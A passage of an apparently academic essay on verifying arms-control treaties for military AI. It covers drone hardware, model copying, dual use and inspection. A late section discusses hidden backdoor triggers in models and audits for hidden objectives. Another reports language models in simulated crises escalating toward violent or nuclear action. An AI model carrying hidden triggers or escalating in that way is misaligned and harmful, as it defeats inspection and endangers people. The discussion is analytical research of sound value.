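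Later that month, the agency took apart a Shahed-136, a type of attack drone that Russia had already been using. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, reports that it contained a Jetson Orin and an infrared camera. The computer could pick out targets by comparing the camera's images with stored models, which the agency described as a new capability for the Shahed. The case supports the invisibility argument with respect to outside observation, because investigators identified a known drone's new capability by opening one up. It also supports Mittelsteadt, because the hardware inside gave them a strong lead.

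The hardware was also recognisable. Nvidia confirmed to the New York Times that the modules photographed in the drones recovered in 2026 were Jetson Orins. The drones were relatively cheap, the kind Mittelsteadt had feared might run AI on ordinary processors. Tom's Hardware gives a starting price of $249 for the Jetson Orin range, so cost is little reason to leave one out. Still, these finds cannot show how many drones run AI on ordinary processors, since a search for AI modules would miss those drones.

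Finding a module did not always show what it was for. When the same agency found a Jetson in the S-71M Monochrome cruise missile in August 2026, it said only that the module may have been used for AI guidance, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Jetson could recognise images and pass the results to a separate system that steers the missile.

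The hardest distinction for inspectors is between AI that helps a person attack and AI that chooses the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes drones with machine vision, which store the image of a target and follow it even if it moves. Ukraine pursued the technology because jamming was cutting the link between drones and their pilots. These drones still relied on a person to tell one target from another, so they might comply with a treaty that requires human approval.

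Mint reports that a pilot generally confirmed the target for earlier Russian AI-guided drones. Ukrainian investigators said that the drones Russia tested between May and July 2026 could make the final decision without a pilot. Both kinds need a computer that can interpret images in flight, so inspectors enforcing a ban on the second kind could not reliably identify it by searching for AI chips.

In the Zaporizhzhia case, the software provided the decisive evidence. The modules from the attack and from intact test drones were not encrypted, so investigators could read the code listing the kinds of object the drones had been trained to attack. They also found the terrain images the drones used to navigate. A state that wanted to hide a treaty violation would presumably encrypt both. The investigators' account also comes from one side in the war, and Nvidia's confirmation supports only what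 they say about the hardware, not about who or what chose the target.

These weapons expose another weakness in Mittelsteadt's scheme. He imagined a drone that releases a weapon, so inspectors could check the release mechanism without examining the navigation system. The V2U and the Shahed crash into their targets, so an AI that steers them in the last seconds of flight also controls the use of force. Inspectors would have to examine the navigation system that the scheme was meant to keep private.

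States could avoid some of these problems by banning the chip itself from certain weapons. A Jetson in a drone would then be a violation regardless of what it was doing. But armies would lose the machine vision that keeps their drones useful under jamming, and a state could still try to cheat by using an ordinary processor. Inspectors would also have to open weapons in peacetime, whereas the Ukrainians could examine wreckage and captured drones without Russia's permission.

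### Whether the argument applies to training large models

A smart bomb looks like a dumb one because its software runs inside a body that the bomb would have anyway. Training a large model, by contrast, takes many chips that a developer would not otherwise need, plus space and power for them.

Mittelsteadt's claim that AI has no standard set of inputs is also much weaker here. McKinsey, his own source on chips, reported in 2019 that data centres used graphics processors for almost all AI training. It said developers might need several hundred servers to train a model on real data, and that models for self-driving cars needed more than 140 servers to detect obstacles with 97 per cent accuracy. In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth suggested that states might limit large-scale compute if they could observe or track it, but warned that more efficient training methods could reduce the amount a developer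 needs.

The argument remains strong for small models. According to McKinsey, a developer could build a first version of a model on a single server and improve its structure with fewer than a hundred servers. A model that recognises fuel tanks and runs on a module costing a few hundred dollars probably does not need a large data centre to train, and a state could train it in an ordinary office building. The lack of a detectable signature is therefore a serious obstacle to a treaty on AI inside weapons, during both training and use.

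The claim that AI leaves no physical trace is wrong for a treaty that covers only the largest models. Inspectors would know which buildings to ask about, though they could still struggle to tell forbidden training from permitted work in the same building.

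## The argument that software can be copied and changed after inspection

Inspectors who know which building to visit still have to check the software inside it. Sceptics object that software is easy to copy and easy to change. These are separate problems, though sceptics often present them as one, and a remedy for one may not solve the other. Inventories are unreliable because a state can show inspectors one copy of a model and keep another elsewhere. A state can also replace the software as soon as the inspectors have approved it and left, so a visit can't establish what will run afterwards.

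### Why an inventory of files cannot balance

Material accountancy is central to nuclear safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008). The method works because a kilogram of plutonium cannot be in two places at once, so if someone steals it, it will be missing from the plant.

The IAEA's equation for material unaccounted for (MUF) does not detect a file being secretly copied to another site. Suppose a data centre starts the year with one copy of a model, and its records show none arriving or leaving. If inspectors find one copy at the end of the year, MUF is (1 + 0 − 0) − 1, or zero. If an engineer had secretly sent a thousand copies to a military base during the year, the inspectors would still find one copy at the data centre, and MUF would still be zero.

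Accounting for physical material also fails at times. According to IAEA slides, a leak at the THORP reprocessing plant in Sellafield, England, lasted from August 2004 to April 2005 and involved 160 kg of plutonium, twenty times the agency's significant quantity. The slides also describe a chemical engineer who took home highly enriched uranium 20 to 25 times over five months, taking 25 to 70 grams each time and staying within the 3 per cent that the accounts wrote off as irretrievable loss. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plants that process plutonium, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

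In the leak and the theft, however, material was missing from where it belonged, so better measurements or more frequent checks could have revealed the loss sooner. Copying a file takes nothing away from its owner, so there is no loss for a measurement to reveal. The number of copies taken also matters little, because a state with one copy of a model can make as many more as it likes.

A hidden copy is more like an undeclared nuclear plant, which accounting cannot find either. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts how Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to facilities that inspectors were visiting. The programme came close to success before the Gulf War exposed it. Baker sees no obvious AI equivalent of the uranium particles that inspectors now look for, and no precedent in nuclear arms control for checking software. *AI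 Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the similar point that existing verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently.

This part of the sceptics' case is sound, but it applies only to things that a state can copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates the physical footprint of data and algorithms as small and that of high-end chips as relatively large, which makes chips easier to account for.

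### Copying a model and using it

A model with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, fills a 2-terabyte file (16 trillion bits) if each parameter takes two bytes. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second moves the file in about 27 minutes. An insider could also carry it out of the building on a 2-terabyte drive, for which Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90.

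For comparison, the IAEA's shortest estimate for turning nuclear material into bomb parts is 7 to 10 days, for plutonium already in metal form. Even 7 days is nearly 400 times as long as the file transfer, so no schedule of inspections could detect the transfer in time.

The comparison is unfair, though, because the state has bomb parts after 7 to 10 days but only a file after 27 minutes. Nitze's standard concerns violations that matter militarily, and a stored model has no military effect until someone runs it. Just holding the trillion-parameter model in memory takes 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If engineers stored each parameter less precisely, in one byte, the model would need 13 chips and take half as long to transfer.

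At about 25 chips per copy, running a thousand copies of the full-size model at once would take about 25,000 chips, so mass use of a stolen or hidden model is much harder to conceal than the theft itself. But a small team could do harm with a single copy, such as by using it to plan cyberattacks, and 25 chips fit easily in an ordinary office building. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and a single copy would fall far below that scale.

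Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how a verifier might keep track of every running copy. They consider it most promising to keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centres from training onward, an approach they estimate would take one to five years to develop. Limiting outgoing traffic would help keep the weights there. At 1 megabit per second, the 2-terabyte file of weights would take about 185 days to send out, but the data centre could still send about 125,000 characters of text every second.

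A data centre is hard to secure when the state running it is also the party suspected of cheating. Companies normally protect their models from outsiders and disloyal employees, but security under a treaty would have to stop the owner, who controls the building and can order staff to take a storage drive out of it. Scher and Thiergart say that security would have to withstand insiders working for the host government, perhaps through international collaboration.

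Another option is to encrypt the model's weights so that only approved chips can read them, though those chips may not be secure enough. A more speculative idea is to run one small but essential part of the model in a monitored centre, so that no copy elsewhere works without it. This fails if a state can reproduce that part.

Another option is to control the chips on which copies could run. Scher and Thiergart think this might be feasible, though very difficult, if a model needs more than about 64 leading chips. If the model can run on consumer hardware, they think no authority could realistically control all the machines. Even then, controls on data-centre chips could have some effect if consumer machines run the model very slowly. Copying is therefore a bigger problem for smaller models, and a treaty would have most trouble with small models that are dangerous even when only a few people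 use them.

### Breakout by software update

The argument that software can be changed after inspection is strongest for weapons. Scharre and Lamberth point out that if a permitted weapon differs from a banned one only in its software, a state can update the software after inspectors leave. It can update a whole fleet far more easily than it could build more missiles or enrichment plants. Mittelsteadt likewise warned that inspections offer certainty only "in the very short term".

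If a state can update all its drones in two hours and attack immediately afterwards, no schedule of inspection visits can meet Nitze's standard. Even continuous monitoring may not be enough, because an alarm that went off as soon as the update began and needed no analysis would still give other states only two hours to act.

Two things weaken this argument. A rival with similar drones could respond by loading similar software just as quickly. That prospect might deter cheating, much as the threat of retaliation deterred gas attacks, but only if the rival has banned software ready, which few treaty negotiators would want to encourage. The cheat also needs to know that the update works. Nitze thought the Soviets would lose confidence in hidden missiles they could not test, and a government may hesitate to start a war with untested targeting software. However, testing software in simulations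 or on a few drones is much easier to conceal than a missile flight, so this restraint is weaker for software.

Researchers have proposed three ways to make an inspection last longer: a fingerprint of the approved code, continuous monitoring, and functions fixed in hardware.

Mittelsteadt's fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the code. Any change to the code produces a completely different string. Inspectors could store the hash without learning what the code contains, then compare it with a new one at the next visit. This would reveal almost any change still in place. A state could evade the check by loading banned software between visits and restoring the approved version before the inspectors return.

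To close this gap, Mittelsteadt imagined a device inside the weapon that regularly computes the fingerprint and broadcasts it to an observer. The device would have to examine the code that controls the weapon, but a cheater could show it an approved copy while running different code on another processor. Inspectors also cannot tell from a fingerprint whether a change was a security fix or a new ability to choose targets, and they learn nothing from it about copies stored elsewhere.

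Mittelsteadt's other device, the radiation sensor, would learn the normal patterns of an approved drone and then raise an alarm when it detected an unfamiliar pattern. He cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. The sensor has the advantage of monitoring what the drone is actually running.

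The sensors would need a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Mittelsteadt warns that ageing circuits, power lines and radar-jamming equipment could change the radiation, as could an AI system that alters itself as it learns. If each sensor raised a false alarm only once every three years, a fleet of 10,000 drones would still produce about nine a day. Inspectors would need to examine those drones quickly, or they would learn to ignore the alarms.

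In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre identify a more dangerous kind of alarm. A military might improve its software just before a conflict, for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Other states would receive an alert and might conclude that the military was cheating. Advance notice of updates could reduce this risk, but a government preparing for war is unlikely to give it. Continuous monitoring also requires states to accept permanent devices on their weapons, which is a bigger concession than allowing occasional visits.

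Lamberth and Scharre's alternative is to put the approved code in read-only memory or build its functions into a specialised chip. This would prevent a remote update, so a cheat would have to replace the part. If a state had 10,000 drones, each replacement took an hour, and 100 technicians worked ten hours a day, the job would take ten days, compared with two hours for the software update. These figures are invented, but they show how hardware could lengthen a weapon's breakout time to near the IAEA's estimate for plutonium metal.

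The approach works only if inspectors can recognise a replaced chip and no other processor in the weapon can take over the chip's job. It would also prevent an army from quickly correcting a fault or adapting to a new kind of jamming. States are much more likely to accept it for a function that rarely changes, such as a switch that will not release a weapon without a person's command, than for the software that recognises targets.

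### Models that anyone can download

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Removing the original file does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. Weights can also leak. Lamberth and Scharre cite LLaMA, a language model that leaked on the internet forum 4chan even though Meta had tried to restrict access to it.

In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre reported that open equivalents of GPT-3, a text model, and DALL·E, an image generator, had appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four months. The figures are not directly comparable because the earlier ones measure how long it took to reproduce two particular models. Still, the later estimate suggests that others can soon match a model's capabilities even if its weights stay secret.

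A short gap between closed models and freely available ones weakens the case for a ban on possession. If a similar model will be free to download in four months, a state that secretly keeps a closed one gains only a four-month advantage. Cheating then matters less, but the ban also achieves less, because every state will soon have the capability. A treaty could preserve the ban's value only by first stopping publication. Lamberth and Scharre suggested something similar when they wrote that export controls on chips might need to extend to trained models above a certain compute threshold.

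The gap could widen quickly if the companies behind the best open models stopped publishing them, although models already released would remain available.

### Limits on possession and limits on new development

A treaty that bans possession of an existing model is close to unverifiable once copies have spread. Inspectors would have to show that no copy exists on any drive in the country, and an empty data centre proves very little. They could more easily verify a ban on a model that has never left a monitored site, but they would have to start monitoring before training finished.

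Informants could reveal a hidden copy, but very few people may know about it. Suppose that each person who knows of a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If three people know about a hidden copy, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. If 500 people know about a secret training project, the chance is over 99 per cent. Baker and colleagues list many people who might know about such a project, including researchers, construction workers, chip suppliers and finance staff, but warn that a state could choose loyal employees and limit what each one knows. If this reduced each person's chance of reporting to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 500 reports the project would fall to about 39 per cent.

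A treaty on new development avoids much of the copying problem, because copying an old model does not produce a better one. But Lamberth and Scharre note that a developer can still adapt an existing model through further training without repeating the expensive first stage. A treaty would therefore have to specify whether the compute already spent on a copied model counts towards the limit.

A data centre can also switch from permitted to forbidden training after an inspection, by loading different software. But the state then has to wait for the result. Suppose the forbidden run takes 90 days and is of little use until it finishes. If inspectors come every 30 days and need 10 days for analysis, and other states need 30 days to respond, the process takes at most 70 days. The treaty then meets Nitze's standard, because other states can respond before the run finishes.

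The margin disappears if the state uses more chips. With three times as many, the same run might take only 30 days, so the 40 days for analysis and response would be too long even with continuous monitoring. The inspection schedule therefore has to account for how many chips a state could bring together. Other states also need to agree on a response in advance, because they have to stop the run before it ends. Once it ends, the state has a finished model it can copy in less than half an hour.

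## The argument that civilian and military AI cannot be told apart

Even if inspectors could find every copy of a model and be sure that nobody would alter it, they would still have to decide whether the treaty allowed it. Sceptics doubt that they could, because much of the AI that armies want is the same AI that shops, farms and hospitals use. This doubt combines three objections to a ban: it would cover too much, too many states would have to join it, and nobody could word it clearly.

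AI is a general-purpose technology, so a ban on it would reach far beyond weapons. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for CNAS, likened AI to computers and the internal combustion engine rather than to missiles or aircraft. Scharre and Lamberth later compared a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Would such a pledge have stopped armies from moving troops on civilian railways? Limiting the ban to military AI doesn't solve the problem, because much military AI is not in weapons. Software that predicts when an engine needs repair harms nobody directly, but it can help an air force keep more aircraft flying.

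The overlap between civilian and military AI is a good reason not to ban AI altogether, but a weak reason to reject limits on particular uses, which is what most campaigners have asked for.

Wide availability raises the number of states that must comply. If each party to a treaty has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it in a given decade, independently of the others, a treaty between two states has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the decade without a violation. With fifty states, the chance is 8 per cent. The United States and the Soviet Union could manage complicated nuclear treaties partly because only two governments had to agree. How far this applies to AI depends on what a treaty limits, since dozens of states could build a model that recognises vehicles, but far fewer could train a leading general model.

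Experts disagree about what counts as AI, so Scharre and Lamberth think "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas". States have also struggled to define other kinds of software. According to Persi Paoli, they still had no agreed definition of a cyber weapon more than twenty years after the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on information technology and international security in 1998. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to its lists in 2013. Security researchers objected that the definition also covered the tools they use to find and fix weaknesses in computers.

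However, a simple focal point can rest on a complicated definition. The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions ban those weapons "under any circumstances", and Scharre and Lamberth point out that the drafters put the complicated exceptions into the weapons' definitions. Scharre and Lamberth think this works only for weapons that already exist, and in 2022 they still counted military AI as an emerging technology. Ukraine has since taken apart drones, which gives drafters real machines to describe.

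### One image-recognition program with three uses

Image recognition shows how hard it can be to identify a program's purpose. A typical program turns a photograph into a list of numbers, *h*, that describes its shapes and textures. A final layer then multiplies this list by a grid of weights, *W*, to get a score for each category:

*s = Wh*

The program picks the category with the highest score. It sorts family photographs if the categories are "beach" and "birthday", inspects crops if they are "healthy leaf" and "blight", and can pick targets if they are "fuel truck" and "radar".

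Suppose the model has 25 million weights, describes each image with 2,048 numbers and chooses among ten categories. The final layer has 20,480 weights, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. An engineer could turn the crop inspector into a target finder by replacing that layer and training the new one on new pictures. The engineer would probably retrain more of the model, since a truck seen from the air looks little like a leaf, but could still reuse most of the original work.

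An inspector with full access could examine all of the following.

| Item | Photo album | Crop inspection | Target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Same | Same | Same |
| Most of the weights | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Categories | "Beach", "birthday" | "Healthy leaf", "blight" | "Fuel truck", "radar" |
| Training pictures | Family photographs | Leaves | Military vehicles, often from above |
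| What a result triggers | The program files a picture | A sprayer switches on | A drone dives |

An inspector could learn nothing about the program's purpose from its code and little from its weights alone, but a lot from its categories, its training pictures and the machinery connected to it. Even if the owner had renamed "fuel truck" as "class 7", the inspector could show the program pictures of fuel trucks and see how it responded. So the claim that civilian and military AI look alike is wrong for a narrow program inside a finished weapon, provided the inspector has full access.

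The claim is stronger for a program that is not yet in a weapon. A traffic-monitoring company also needs software that recognises trucks, so that ability alone doesn't show a military purpose. The claim is stronger still for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, point out that developers can fine-tune one such model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) for seemingly unrelated uses. The military uses they list include labelling satellite images and selecting targets.

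With some of these models, the user describes what to look for, so there may be no list of categories for an inspector to read. An inspector at the developer's office would learn that the model can find fuel trucks, but not who will use it to find them or why. To learn that, the inspector would have to visit the user.

### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to explain why states have managed to control some dual-use technologies but not others. They argue that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone explains little. They attribute the difference to two properties that vary between technologies.

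Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how much its military and civilian development differ, where and how states deploy it, and how quickly a state can convert it from one use to the other. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more information to detect cheating.

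Integration is how widely and deeply a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses spread furthest. When integration is high, inspectors checking one item will see much else that the host wants to keep secret. For example, an inspector looking for armed drones at a drone factory could also learn how the country builds its other drones.

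Vaynman and Volpe applied these ideas to 24 weapons technologies. Some changed over time, so the researchers counted 29 cases.

| | Niche technology | Highly integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects (2 cases): long-range missiles since 1970, space technology before 1970 | States rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections (16 cases): warships, aircraft, artillery |
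| **Hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspections may be acceptable (6 cases): nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone" (5 cases): cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

Civilian and military long-range rockets became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964, the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans demanded inspections of both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections in the talks that produced the first limits on ballistic missiles.

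Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets repeatedly asked to count the US Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it wasn't one. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might reveal too much about American forces.

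Vaynman and Volpe also place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face insurmountable challenges. They argue that any sign of a system's purpose will lie deep in its source code, and that governments won't show that code to rivals because similar code will run throughout their forces and industries. They suggest regulating how states behave instead.

This is the most careful version of the sceptical case, but its conclusion about AI is an extrapolation, because AI is not one of the 24 technologies Vaynman and Volpe studied. They left out components and technologies that only improve other weapons, which would exclude most military AI. They explain that including these would have made their theory look stronger than it is, because states often had little reason to limit them. Cyber weapons are the closest case they examined.

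The sample is also small, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. Among technologies that are hard to distinguish, three of the six niche cases produced agreements, compared with one of the five highly integrated cases, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. Highly integrated technologies also tend to be militarily valuable, so states may have refused to limit them for that reason rather than because of inspections. The archives support the argument better than the counts do. American officials sought a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, and according to their own records, verification was the obstacle.

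Even if the theory is right, the history of rockets gives some hope, because it shows that states can change how easily military and civilian uses of a technology can be told apart. Armies could use only models they had trained themselves, on military data and in separate data centres. Rivals would then know which data centres were used for military AI. But armies would have to give up the convenience of adapting commercial models, and so far they have shown little sign of wanting to.

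### Where the difference might show

The difficulty of telling civilian and military AI apart also varies by stage of development. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applied Vaynman and Volpe's ideas to each stage of developing foundation models. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, a developer of such models, agrees that they are generally hard to distinguish by purpose. Development starts with data, algorithms and compute, all of which have both civilian and military uses. The same chips, for example, can model the climate or simulate a military campaign. He nonetheless considers compute the most promising of the three for telling civilian and military development apart.

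A trained model is no easier to classify as civilian or military. Hickey's examples include a medical model that could help with battlefield triage and a customer-service model that could analyse intelligence. The more general the model, the less work it takes to adapt it to another field.

The difference between civilian and military AI is more likely to show at deployment, when a military faces what Hickey calls convertibility costs. It may have to connect the model to weapons, test it in military conditions and make it work with older systems. The longer this work takes, the more time outsiders have to notice it.

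The work and equipment needed to put civilian AI to military use vary greatly with the task. Engineers putting a vision model in a missile need the missile, a suitable computer and test flights, while an officer who wants a chatbot to summarise intercepted messages may need only an account and a secure connection. A treaty therefore has a better chance of separating civilian from military AI in weapons than in offices, although office software can also help an army fight.

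Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, thinks even weapons that use AI are hard to identify. In a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, he describes a "double-distinguishability problem". Software with military uses, such as tools for cyberattacks, is likely to be on both civilian and military networks. Within the armed forces, a drone that uses AI is also very hard to tell from one that doesn't. Kahl still wants Washington and Beijing to share information and notify each other of exercises, because he thinks the task is difficult but not hopeless.

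### How states controlled submarines and gas

States regulated weapons built on general-purpose technologies long before AI. Submarines depended on the internal combustion engine and poison gas on industrial chemistry, yet states wrote rules for both without banning engines or chemistry. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the size and design of submarines. Limits on submarines and aircraft broke down in war, but Scharre and Lamberth observe that this was not because states couldn't define these weapons or control their civilian uses. They think complete bans on both might have worked.

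These examples show that weapons can be controlled even when they come from a general-purpose technology. They are less useful on the question of verification, because a submarine looks nothing like a tractor even if both have diesel engines, while new software doesn't change a drone's shape.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a closer precedent because it defines weapons by purpose. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Waterworks, for example, use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, and Germany used it as a weapon in the First World War. The convention doesn't need to classify chlorine itself as civilian or military. It also lets police use tear gas on rioters but bans soldiers from using it as a method of warfare. Scharre and Lamberth find this perverse, but it shows that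 a treaty can permit a substance in one setting and forbid it in another.

A treaty on AI could copy this structure. It might permit image recognition in general but forbid its use to select human targets without a person's approval. Drafters would not have to define AI, and the crop inspector would remain legal.

Such a rule would be harder to check than the chemical one. Inspectors would have reason to question a waterworks that held far more chlorine than its customers need, but a crop-inspection company would need only one copy of its model to supply an army. Vaynman and Volpe also point to a political difference. Chemical weapons belonged to specialised units, so inspections revealed little about the rest of an army. The main resistance came from the chemical industry, which pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. Governments would have both military and commercial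 reasons to resist inspections of AI.

Persi Paoli notes that verifiers in the chemical and biological fields rely more on risk assessment and spot checks than on strict accounts of every item. Inspectors of AI might similarly focus on the companies most likely to supply an army. They would miss some violations, and whether that mattered would depend on how much harm a single violation could do.

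### Rules for particular decisions

Some rules do not depend on a definition of AI. "Only a human may order the use of nuclear weapons" applies equally to a neural network, a simple program and a clockwork timer. Biden and Xi could therefore commit themselves to human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2024 without agreeing on what AI is. The rule also covers no civilian activity, and only the few states with nuclear weapons have to comply. The three objections at the start of this section have little force against a rule of this kind.

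But states still have to agree on what human control means. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese contributors to the exchange with Sisson, warns that the person supposedly in charge often gives only formal approval, with little real chance to intervene. The same problem affects the information leaders receive. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the Pentagon's plan for linking its forces, known as Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming data. One of the plan's five priorities is to connect nuclear command and communications to this system. A president could personally give every launch order and still rely on software to judge whether an attack was under way.

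A narrow rule can deal with this by naming the steps a person must carry out, such as confirming an attack from a second source. Naming them makes the rule longer and less useful as a focal point. The rule removes the problem of telling civilian and military AI apart, but outsiders would still struggle to see whether a state was following it.

### Commercial models in military service

In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre expected militaries to adopt AI gradually, and many military systems were then separate products for narrow tasks. In 2024, Hickey reported that militaries were testing Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP, which use foundation models, to assess battlefields and plan operations. The 2026 paper on AI researchers and arms control cites 2024 announcements by Anduril, Microsoft and Lockheed Martin as evidence that defence contractors are forming partnerships with leading AI companies.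 It also describes contractors' software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes targets.

Partnerships are weaker evidence than use in combat. The 2026 paper says only that leading models will "likely" augment existing military tools. It also notes that in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office recommended a framework to guide investment in the allied version of JADC2 and measure its progress, which suggests that the programme was still far from complete.

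Researchers have put commercial models into simulated military roles using only written instructions. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. Xu and colleagues found similar dangers in twelve newer models in 2025. Because the instructions did not change the models' weights, an inspector who examined GPT-4's weights before and after the experiment would have found no difference. A real command post differs from a simulation, though, and an army would demand much more testing before using a model in one.

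Commercial hardware has also moved into military use, as the Jetson modules in Russian drones showed. An inspector who found such modules in a warehouse could not tell where they would end up. The evidence suggests that civilian and military AI have become harder to tell apart since 2021, most clearly for general models and computer parts. Finished weapons can still be distinguished because they need military bodies, military data and tests.

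### Limits that apply whatever the purpose

A treaty can also avoid the need to tell civilian and military AI apart by limiting all AI development above a compute threshold, a set amount of training compute. Inspectors would only have to establish how much compute a developer had used, perhaps by monitoring its chips. Such a treaty would also need fewer parties, since few states can train the largest models. A number is a clear focal point for agreement, as long as everyone counts compute in the same way.

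Governments have used numerical thresholds to control software before. In the late 1990s, American rules required an export licence for encryption with keys longer than 40 bits. Officials could check the length of a key without knowing who would use it, but the rule applied to banks as well as to foreign armies.

A compute threshold would impose the same kind of burden. Hickey cites research suggesting that applications built on foundation models could help with about half of the tasks in the economy, so a low limit could be very expensive. A high limit would affect fewer companies, and states could require notification or safety tests instead of banning large training runs. But a small model that picks targets would fall below any limit ordinary businesses could tolerate, so a threshold can't replace rules on weapons.

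Companies would probably ask for exemptions for civilian work. If negotiators agreed, inspectors would again have to judge the purpose of each training run, and a government that wanted to cheat would call its run civilian. The treaty would avoid this problem only if the limit had no exemptions. Inspectors would then have to enter data centres where commercial and military customers may share chips, and the owners would have both commercial and military secrets to protect.

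## The argument that inspections would reveal too much and explain too little

Armies and AI companies both have secrets that inspectors might see. Sceptics add that inspectors who saw everything might still not know whether the state was complying. Mittelsteadt lists these problems separately, as secrecy and complexity, but each makes the other worse. Inspectors who can't understand what they see will ask to see more, which gives their hosts more reason to fear exposing secrets.

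### Seeing everything and understanding little

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. A drone's program might contain a line that releases a bomb only after the pilot presses a button, and an inspector who reads code can find it. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, has no such line. The code that runs it is short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and what the network has learned is stored in its weights. Mittelsteadt writes that even the most talented engineers cannot decipher the software that training produces.

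An inspector who read one weight per second without a break would take about 290 days to finish a vision model with 25 million weights, and about 32,000 years to finish a language model with a trillion. Reading them by computer is much faster but helps little, because a single weight means nothing by itself. Whether a vision model recognises a fuel truck depends on how huge numbers of weights combine.

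Inspectors could test the model instead of reading it. If they show it *n* pictures and it never breaks the rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that it breaks the rule in fewer than about 3/*n* cases, or one in a thousand after 3,000 tests. But this holds only for pictures like those in the test. A state could train a model to follow the rule unless a picture contains a particular signal, such as a pattern painted on a roof, and random testing would almost certainly miss this exception.

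Full access to the weights may not reveal such a trigger either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide one in some simple kinds of model so well that no practical test of the weights will find it. Their proof for full access does not extend to today's large models, so it raises the possibility of undetectable triggers in them but does not establish it.

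Research into how a network reaches its answers, known as interpretability, has made inspection somewhat more promising. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The successful teams also searched the training data and probed the model's behaviour, so the experiment does not show how much they could have learned from the weights alone.

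Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of the company's Claude models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see the model arrive at Texas before Austin. They found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and nobody had trained the model to mislead them. An inspector with such tools might find evidence of a forbidden ability, but could not certify that a model has no such ability.

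These results are a problem for a treaty because the teams that found the hidden aim needed the weights and the training data, the things a state would least want to give a rival.

### Why a state may refuse to show it

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing not to have one. Their failure to agree is usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found this explanation incomplete, because a state can dispel its rival's fear by allowing inspections. They wanted to know why states so often refuse to allow them.

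In their model, one state could arm, and the other could respond by arming too or by going to war. Under a deal, the second state rewards the first for not arming. It can afford the reward because the deal saves both states the cost of an arms race. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough that the first state is better off complying, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement is that the second state must not learn so much from monitoring that it would rather use the knowledge against the first than keep the deal.

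If we ignore the fact that states value future gains less than present ones, the transparency requirement is

*[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ λG − k*,

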